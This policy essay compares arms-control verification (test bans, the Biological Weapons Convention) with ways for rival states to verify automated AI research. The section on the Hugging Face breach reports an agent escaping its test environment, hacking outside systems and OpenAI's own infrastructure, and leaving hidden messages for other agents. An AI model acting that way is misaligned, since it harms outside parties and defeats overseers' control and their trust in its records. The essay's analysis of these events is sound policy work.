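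The definition of a large run would need regular revision too, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a given model. Developers might also find ways to improve models through many small runs, then argue that the agreement does not cover the new method, as the Reagan administration did about lasers.

The ABM Treaty's line between laboratory research and field testing would also work less well for AI. Its negotiators could leave laboratory research unrestricted because a laser that worked on a bench threatened nobody until someone built and tested a weapon. Automated AI research may produce agents in the laboratory that speed up the next round of research. A treaty whose limits began with large training runs would still allow those agents to search for better algorithms between runs, which is when a rival most fears an acceleration.

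## Nuclear test bans and the ban on biological weapons

The ABM Treaty did not cover laboratory research because neither side could observe the other's. Other agreements came closer to restricting research. Limits on nuclear testing curbed the experiment weapon designers relied on most, and the Biological Weapons Convention banned states from developing a whole class of weapons.

### The 150-kiloton limit

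In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They settled for a partial limit because their governments had long been deadlocked over a complete ban. According to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House account, the United States wanted some on-site inspection to supplement its distant seismic stations, but the Soviet Union insisted that none was needed.

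The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining within the American government. As van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification*, the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits. The highest was probably chosen because it disrupted American weapons plans the least.

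The limit did not apply until April 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested warheads at two to seven times that limit. The director of one of its weapons laboratories later told Congress that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles and a new bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. An AI agreement with a delayed start would similarly encourage developers on both sides to bring forward their largest training runs.

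### Ten years of argument about rock

Seismic stations abroad can record the waves from an underground explosion, and analysts estimate its yield from their magnitude, using a formula calibrated on earlier explosions of known yield. American analysts had calibrated theirs mainly in Nevada, where unusually hot rock beneath the test site absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old and cold, so an explosion of the same yield sends out stronger waves.

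The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an assessment by the US National Academies, gives formulas for small explosions that show the size of the problem. For a yield of $Y$ kilotons, the magnitude is

$$m = 4.45 + \log_{10} Y$$

where waves travel well, and 0.40 lower where they travel poorly. A 1-kiloton explosion in good rock therefore registers 4.45. An analyst who wrongly used the formula for poor rock would calculate a yield of $10^{0.40}$, or about 2.5 kilotons. The Americans had already made this mistake with a test of their own. In 1965 they exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300.

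Soon after April 1976, Air Force monitors began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. Their scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the yield estimates needed a correction for geology. They recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data implied, because they wanted to avoid missing a real violation. As a result, legal tests near the limit looked like violations, and from 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

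Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations to the neglected geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that most of the suspicious tests came from a single area. But geology that made explosions look too large would also produce such a cluster. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates that might exceed 150 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine, all of them lay within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was complying.

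Officials also misread the random error. They described the estimates as accurate to a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials therefore told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300, but a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or less.

Random errors also shrink when analysts average several measurements. If each of $n$ independent measurements is accurate to a factor of $K$, their average is accurate to a factor of

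$$K^{1/\sqrt{n}}.$$

If each yield estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, averaging the estimates from ten tests reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.25. Ten tests at 200 kilotons, a third above the limit, would therefore have been recognizable as a violation. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that comes from wrong assumptions about the test site's geology, because that error shifts every estimate in the same direction.

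The remedy was to learn the true yield of a few explosions at each site. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of this data, but only after ratification, and the United States refused to ratify because it doubted that it could measure the yields. It didn't receive the Soviet data until June 1988.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. In 1987, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva and agreed to settle the dispute by experiment. Each country would explode a device, the United States in Nevada and the Soviet Union at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and both sides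 would take measurements at each site.

CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion of 17 August 1988 at 155 to 163 kilotons, which made it an apparent American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department announced that the test had been within the limit, and it probably had been, since CORRTEX was accurate only to a factor of about 1.3. After the Semipalatinsk explosion on 14 September, a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive.

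CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests, because it needs a hole drilled in advance. A former Pentagon official said in 1988 that opponents of a complete test ban saw this as an advantage, because work on CORRTEX took time away from monitoring such a ban. The dispute over measurement was therefore partly about whether to stop testing at all, which better seismology could not settle.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it provided for seismic monitoring, on-site inspection of tests planned above 35 kilotons, and yield measurement by CORRTEX or a similar method for those planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

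A similar joint experiment could be worth trying for AI. Two governments could each hand over an older model, which would reveal few current secrets, evaluate the other's with their own methods, and then compare the results with the developer's records of computing and test scores. Each would learn in advance how badly its methods misjudge foreign models. Benchmark tuning might distort these evaluations as geology distorted estimates of nuclear yields, because a developer that tunes its models to American tests will look stronger on them than one that doesn't. The calibration would not last, because a new training method can change how test scores relate to real ability, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stays the same.

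### Small tests under a complete ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size. It is still not in force because it lacks ratification by nine states whose approval it requires, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. The Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* nevertheless credits the treaty, which has 187 signatories, with a de facto halt to testing. North Korea is the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

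The National Research Council assessed how large a nuclear test a state could hide in violation of the treaty. In much of Europe and Asia, the treaty's primary seismic network had a 90% chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion in favorable rock. A state that wanted a 90% chance of escaping detection would have had to stay below about 35 tons. Repeated tests increase the risk of being caught, since three tests of that size have only a $0.9^3$, or 73%, chance of all going unnoticed.

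A state cheating on a test ban could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. In a 1966 American experiment, a 380-ton explosion in a salt cavity looked from a distance like one of about 5 tons. But an earlier, much larger nuclear explosion had created that cavity. A state that dug its own would have to hide the work and would not know in advance how well the muffling would work. The council concluded that, across Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a cautious cheat would have to keep even a muffled explosion below 1 kiloton.

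It then compared the tests a state could hide with the tests worth conducting. The table gives its assessment for states with long testing experience, such as Russia and China.

| Size of explosion | Chance of hiding it | What the state could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 ton | likely to stay hidden | safety checks, some checks of simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tons | may stay hidden, depending on the place | some low-yield weapons |
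| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | poor, unless muffled | proof tests of compact weapons |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | unlikely | some low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
| More than 10 kilotons | none | new types of thermonuclear weapon |

The treaty also allows weapons research through computer simulation, laser fusion experiments and subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has maintained its arsenal this way, and Russia and China have modernised theirs. But simulations are reliable only for designs close to those already tested. The council judged that Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests to be confident in a new type of strategic weapon outside that range. It also judged that American intelligence and a completed international network would probably detect those tests.

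The treaty therefore leaves states free to make small improvements but makes large ones hard to achieve in secret, which is close to what a state that fears a sudden AI advance would want. It also favors the states with the longest record of tests, just as a ban on large training runs would favor whichever state already had the best models.

Very small tests still cause suspicion. In 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the treaty's monitoring organisation had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. It could not tell what caused them because they were far below about 500 tonnes, the size from which it can identify a likely nuclear explosion. The treaty allows inspections only once it is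 in force. Even then, the National Research Council expected inspectors to have a high chance of finding evidence only of tests above about 100 tons.

The test ban works because developing a new strategic warhead requires explosions too large to hide with confidence. Many useful AI experiments, by contrast, are far too small for satellites to find, according to figures that Scher reports. A ban on large training runs might still limit a secret laboratory to modest advances, because the laboratory could not test its ideas at full scale. The size of those advances would depend on how many good ideas cannot be recognized in small experiments, and nobody outside the AI companies has a good estimate of that number.

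### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, could not rely on a visible test. It also could not ban the relevant activities outright, because a laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax, and fermenters used to make medicines can also make biological weapons. The convention therefore prohibits developing, producing or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, along with weapons to deliver them. It does not mention research, and it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

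The Soviet Union helped to launch the convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of vaccine and pharmaceutical work. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it.

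Britain and the United States understood the scale of the Soviet programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that suggested weapons work, but their hosts said it was for defence against disease. Whether work violates the convention depends on its purpose, so the visitors had to prove intent as well as the presence of equipment.

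President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military sites. Russian teams inspected private pharmaceutical plants, which annoyed American industry, but the three governments never agreed on rules for military laboratories. The visits ended in the mid-1990s with the main Russian military sites still closed to outsiders. The most successful visit may have been one that Soviet officials made to American sites in December 1991. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated the next year, had assumed that the United States had an offensive programme, and said the visit convinced him that it did not.

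From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a verification protocol with compulsory declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and would endanger biodefence work and commercial secrets. Critics found these two objections hard to reconcile, but the objections fit the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because visits limited enough to protect secrets may also miss a violation.

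Members are still looking for a substitute. According to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026), their current working group's mandate covers compliance, verification and confidence-building. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports that the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report and that the chair scheduled another session for February.

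### The yearly returns

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they widened the list. These returns are the nearest precedent for a state declaring its AI research. Each government reports:

- its high-containment laboratories
- its biodefence research programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- its policy on publishing research
- relevant laws
- past offensive and defensive programmes
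- vaccine factories

The form's questions on biodefence are surprisingly detailed. They cover each main site's laboratory floor area, staff numbers and disciplines, funding amounts and sources, organisms under study, and recent publications. A comparable AI form could cover how many people and chips a site devotes to research, how many research agents it runs, and what they work on.

Roughly half of the Biological Weapons Convention's nearly 190 members now file a confidence-building return in a given year, and for most of the scheme's history fewer did. Nobody verifies the returns. The UN office that collects them publishes a return only if the state consents, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and adds that hardly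 anyone analyses them. The Soviet Union filed returns in the late 1980s while running a secret biological weapons programme.

The timetable would be too slow for AI. Each return is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. If state B's tenfold yearly improvement in the chip-counting example began in January, B would overtake A in August, but A would not learn this from B's return until the following April, even if B filed on time and told the truth. Quarterly returns would shorten the delay, but A would still depend on B's honesty.

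The convention's test of purpose applies even less well to AI research. In biology, a peaceful purpose is reassuring because a state that develops only vaccines does not acquire a weapon. But a company that automates AI research purely to sell better software may still produce a system that its government can use for cyber operations or weapons design. Even if a rival verified that all the researchers had commercial motives, it might be just as afraid of the result.

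## Disclosing how AI research agents are used inside companies

The yearly reports that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention cover laboratories, staff and funding. A rival would learn more from an AI version if it also covered how much of the research AI agents do and how fast the resulting models improve. Only the companies have that information, and existing laws require them to disclose very little of it.

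### What companies could report

In August 2026, IFP drew up a list of disclosures for American AI companies. The table shows the items that matter most to a rival state and how each could mislead it.

| Disclosure | What a rival would learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models' skill at engineering, running experiments and planning research | which parts of the work agents can take over | the company picks tests that suit its story |
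| Share of work delegated to agents, and how often people review it | how far human attention still limits the pace | the share depends on how the company counts tasks |
| Gap between internal and released models | how far public tests lag behind | the company leaves its newest model out |
| Division of computing among training, other research and customers | whether chips are moving into research | one pool of chips can serve several purposes |
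| Incidents | how well the company controls its agents | the company may not have noticed them |

For a fearful state, the best item on IFP's list is each company's rate of progress in effective compute, with separate figures for training, algorithms, data and other sources. In the chip-counting example, a truthful figure from B would have shown state A the rate of improvement that the declarations left out. IFP also suggests comparing the computing power used for experiments designed by AI with that used for experiments designed by people. A rise in this ratio would be an early sign that researchers had begun to let AI choose the experiments.

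But IFP doesn't want Congress to make companies publish most of this. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. It hopes companies will publish the rest voluntarily, and argues that leading developers in both America and China probably know the industry-wide technical measures already. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. That exception is sensible for an American think tank, but those breakthroughs would most change the rate of progress, so a voluntary report could omit what a rival most wants to see.

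In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to compel leading AI developers to give it information privately. That September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but never finalised it.

### When a company should notify its government

Regular reports could miss a sudden change, so some researchers have also proposed notifications. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds, following a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The co-authors include researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua universities and at American safety organisations, so Chinese and American specialists have already agreed on some definitions.

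- Agents pass the first threshold when a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.
- They pass the second when they can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

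By the first threshold, companies should understand how their systems are trained and tested and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, but they are not expected to notify anyone. By the second, they should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally.

This is probably the wrong way round for a rival. A company can estimate whether it has passed the first threshold. If agents multiply the pace of its research by $G$, giving them up costs a share of

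$$1 - \frac{1}{G}$$

of that pace. Laying off half the staff should cost at most half of it, so any $G$ above 2 passes the test. If losing half the staff would cost only 30%, a $G$ of about 1.4 is enough. Anthropic privately estimated its own gain from AI at just below 2, so it may have passed the first threshold already.

Nobody can measure the second threshold in the same way. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for it, because developers may be unable to forecast whether a run of improvements will continue beyond a year. They also call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Even a prompt notice at the second threshold could leave a rival with less than a year to respond, so an international agreement would do better to require notice at the first.

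### Laws and bills on internal use

California's SB 53 was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The table compares it with other laws and bills as they stood in early December 2026.

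| Law or bill | What it requires on internal use | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | a published safety framework, risk summaries every three months, incident reports within 15 days | the public gets the framework, a state office the rest | in force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | a published safety framework | the public | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | disclosures about models, with an exemption for some internal uses | regulators | in force |
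| FRONTIER Act (federal) | a published safety framework, periodic risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours | the public gets the framework, the Commerce Department the rest | in a House committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal) | reports on internal models that can speed up AI research | the federal government | introduced in June 2026 |

A safety framework describes how a company identifies and manages catastrophic risks. Both state laws require frameworks to cover models in internal use, but IFP points out that neither requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research, so a company could publish an excellent framework without revealing how fast its research is progressing. Companies may also redact their SB 53 frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

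Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European regulators receive disclosures directly, whereas SB 53 makes developers publish them. But recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exemption covers a model it keeps for research.

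The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to addressing what worries a rival state. It would require a report on any internal model that has shown, when unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The word "unprompted" could be a large loophole, since companies mostly prompt their research agents to do this work.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched a year later with only 10²⁵, and the bill would not cover the newer model. The biggest developers will keep training larger models, so the bill would still cover them. It might not cover a small, efficient model built for research,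 even if that model did more than any other to speed up progress.

Neither federal bill is close to becoming law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. He told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a committee hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the text, of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress begins in January will lapse.

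### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an unidentified intruder had broken into its systems. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. During an evaluation, an internal agent that used two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, had escaped its test environment and broken into several outside systems.

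IFP found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. In California's case, this is probably because SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would probably have covered the breach.

A legal deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose the incident any sooner, though. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind it to 20 July. OpenAI went public a day later, well within the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act would allow. Most of the delay came before the discovery, and a reporting rule cannot warn rivals about something the company does not yet know.

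The first account was also incomplete. In *Import AI 468*, Clark summarises a later talk in which OpenAI staff explained that the agents had begun by leaving messages for one another in a software repository. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw, but the agents then broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. If agents can take over the machines they run on, a company's records of what they did may be wrong even when nobody at the company is lying.

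The disclosure also revealed to foreign governments that OpenAI had an unreleased prototype and that its agents could exploit previously unknown software flaws. A rival's intelligence service will read an incident report for clues to what the next model can do, even though the report is meant to be about safety.

### What a rival would need before relying on the reports

A rival government can read very little of what companies now report. SB 53's incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, according to Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation. Starting in January 2027, the public will instead get a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names, according to a California Legislature analysis. The FRONTIER Act's summaries of internal risk would also be confidential. These rules make sense for their purpose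 of informing a home government without exposing trade secrets.

The two governments would have to agree to exchange such reports before a rival could use them. The reports would need to cover the pace of research as well as its risks, and both sides would need to agree on definitions in advance and report on the same dates. Annual reports would be too infrequent, but quarterly ones might be enough for the pace that METR found at Anthropic. The rival would still need a way to check the figures.

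The obvious place to start is a company's logs, which record which jobs ran on which chips and who or what started them. IFP describes power meters, attached outside the chips, that could be used to check part of these records. Training tends to use more power than inference and produces large synchronised peaks, while inference is steadier. Meter readings might therefore show that a company had understated its training, unless it disguised the load. But they could not distinguish research agents from customers' chatbots.

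Inspectors could also rerun a small random sample of the declared jobs to see whether the results match, much as tax officials audit a few returns. None of these tools is mature, and IFP estimates that only about 50 people in the world work on them.

Whistleblowers could reveal what is missing from the logs. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law, and large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. A doubling in the pace of research is not illegal or, by itself, clearly a catastrophic danger, so an engineer who reported one might have no protection. If companies had a legal duty to report the pace accurately, a false report would be a violation, and employees could be protected for exposing it. But the engineer would be speaking to an American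 authority, and telling a foreign government might well be a crime. A rival state could hear the warning only if the agreement named an international body that staff could lawfully contact.

The FRONTIER Act would have a third party audit each large developer every year, and neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other. The bill also provides for assessments of the largest developers by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. An earlier draft called for audits every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

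The yearly auditors would check whether a company follows its own framework, so they could approve a company whose research had just become five times as fast. Beijing also has little reason to trust a body that Washington licenses.

Embedded evaluators look the most promising of these checks because, working inside a company, they can question its staff, look at data as it arrives and notice changes that happen between reports. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026).

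METR's stay at Anthropic showed that such access is valuable, but its weakness was that Anthropic could redact the report. A rival state would want evaluators to have the right to release a short list of agreed figures without the company's approval, and a guarantee that the company couldn't end their access when the figures became alarming.

A rival state would also want a say in who the evaluators are. IFP suggests placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, inside the companies. This would inform Washington, which currently has little view of the companies' internal models, but it would do little to reassure Beijing. Chinese evaluators inside an American laboratory would reassure Beijing far more, but they would also learn how to train the models. This is a severe case of the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

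A team from a third country, acceptable to both sides, could lower the risk. IFP also mentions an AI system that would read the sensitive records, report only whether anyone had breached the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Both states would first have to trust this system, and each would have an incentive to trick it.

### Whether openness slows a race

Accurate figures would not necessarily lead anyone to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. The leader's advances raise the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Each company profits from its own progress and loses from its rival's.

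If each company sees at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the proportional gain from a little more technology no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. In one of their examples, profits grow with a company's own technology at rate $\beta$, $\gamma$ measures how strongly a lead shifts market share, and the risk starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows at rate $\kappa$. The latest stopping time is

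$$\tau = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\beta + \gamma/2}{\lambda_0}.$$

With the illustrative values $\beta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.4$, this is about 3.5 units of time. If a lead had no effect on market share ($\gamma = 0$), both would have stopped after about 1.0. Rivalry therefore makes both continue developing the technology for much longer before stopping, even when nothing is hidden.

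That limit can disappear if each company learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped. Both may then have an incentive to race until disaster strikes. Faster news rules this out in the basic model, but it also tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company also suspects its rival is the kind that never stops. The race always ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever when trust is high. At levels of trust in between, either outcome is possible, and more transparency can at first make matters worse. With quicker detection, a company loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, so an arrangement in which both would have stopped immediately can fail. Stopping becomes self-enforcing again only when detection is faster still.

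The model has two limits as a guide to reassuring a frightened state. In the model, what matters is learning that a rival has stopped, whereas most of IFP's disclosures would show how fast a rival is moving. The model also assumes a disaster that ruins both sides equally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that it may apply to the United States and China, which could be true if both governments fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other. A state that mainly fears its rival's success instead faces Fearon's commitment problem, which better information doesn't solve.

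Fudenberg and Koh's next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives stronger support for reporting the gap between a company's internal and released models. It models companies that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The companies can voluntarily keep pace with safety research if running ahead of it is risky enough. Hidden internal models make this harder to sustain, because the longer a company can conceal a new model before deploying it, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by running ahead. Reporting the gap would reduce that gain, provided that the reports cover the newest models.

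### When the truth is alarming

One objection to disclosure is that an honest report may show that a takeoff has begun, which could provoke the reaction that disclosure was meant to prevent.

The invented numbers from the start make the trade-off clearer. Two equal states divide 100 in each of ten periods, and fighting now would bring state A 400 in all. Suppose they split the stake evenly unless B's AI jumps ahead after the first period, which would leave A with 15 in each of the remaining nine. Peace is worth 500 to A without a jump and 185 with one. If A puts the probability of a jump at $p$, it expects

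$$500 - 315p$$

from peace, and it will wait as long as $p$ is below about 32%.

A truthful and credible report from B can prevent a war if A would otherwise attack, but it can cause one if A would otherwise wait. If A thinks there is a 50% chance of a jump, it will attack unless it learns more, so the report would prevent war in the half of cases where no jump is coming. If A puts the chance at 20%, it would wait without a report, and the report would lead to war in the one case in five where a jump is coming.

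Anthropic's automation figures and the open letter from AI company employees made complacency hard to justify by late 2026. A government that kept quiet could not assume its rival's suspicions would stay low.

If B can choose when to report, it will be tempted to stop once the figures look alarming, and A will take the silence as confirmation of its fears. A fixed schedule, agreed before the figures become alarming, would remove that choice. A would also learn bad news more gradually, which would give it time to bargain or speed up its own research.

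### Projects that no company would report

The second objection is harder to answer. Even if all the figures from companies in state B are accurate, B's government could still be running its own laboratory.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and IFP recommends a highly secure government facility that could receive sensitive models from companies. IFP has good reasons, chiefly protection against theft. It cites an estimate by RAND, a research institute, that a full-scale version would cost $277–345 million, which is small compared with what the leading developers spend. To Beijing, though, the facility would be a place where America's best research model might be hidden.

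Company reports could narrow the possibilities for a secret project if they covered every transfer of a model to a government and if the companies' chips added up to the national total. The project would then have to use chips outside the inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain untraced worldwide, which would be enough for a serious effort if one state held a large share of them.

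Such a project could use a stolen foreign model instead of one from its own country's companies. IFP warns that well-resourced state hackers can already steal leading models, and that a foreign government could use a stolen one to automate its own research. State B's companies might report no transfer, no missing chips and no change of pace while a government laboratory used a copy of state A's best model.

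## Limits on recursive self-improvement and on AI research itself

Company reports, even honest ones, do not stop research from speeding up, so several groups have proposed restricting the research itself. The mildest proposal would require human involvement whenever an AI system improves itself. A stricter one would slow automated research once it passes an agreed threshold, and the strictest would ban most work on more capable general-purpose AI.

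### Human approval and assistance

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, which matters because AI mostly improves AI by helping to build a successor, not by rewriting itself.

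Read literally, the rule would bar developers from building a system capable of unassisted self-improvement, even if the system never used that ability. The scientists would also require developers to show, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the line. But nobody can yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so leading developers would struggle to meet that standard.

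Governments could more easily enforce the rule as a limit on conduct, but then it would allow a lot. People still took part in all of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, so the company could have claimed to comply while its models improved about twice as fast as before.

Much also depends on what counts as "approval". Suppose 20 people review the changes that agents propose to a company's training code, each working eight hours a day. If they spend an hour on each change, the team can approve 160 a day. If they spend five minutes, it can approve 1,920. Humans explicitly approve every change either way, and a rival could not tell from outside how long each review took.

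A rule that a person must take part in each round of improvement would prevent the singularity that Ord describes, because the rounds couldn't shrink towards zero length. The gain in each round could still be large enough to frighten a rival.

Chinese officials have shown interest in the subject. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing, who responded enthusiastically. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a warning from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" that might exceed human control.

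### Pacing after a threshold

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, names no thresholds and does not call for slower research now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

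The signatories argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. His colleague Geoff Penington warned that coordination between companies would raise antitrust problems. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft, because he expects security measures to be useless once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest.

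The American government already has some power over finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls. But restricting who may use a finished model does not necessarily slow research on the next one.

IFP has proposed a more rule-like form of pacing. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. IFP does not think current automation justifies this step. Even crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources, so a rival state could not count on research slowing down.

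IFP leaves open what the thresholds should measure. A limit on the share of research that agents do would be easy to evade, because staff could sign off on trivial steps and record the work as shared. A limit on the speed of progress would not require working out who did what, but speed is hard to measure. Suppose an agreement had set the threshold at twice Anthropic's earlier pace. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace, so METR could not have said whether Anthropic was in breach, even after 11 weeks inside the company.

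It would be hard to judge whether a company had really moved resources away from capabilities research. An agent working on safety may write much the same code as one working on capabilities, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it a better researcher. A company that moved chips to serving customers could return them to research within days.

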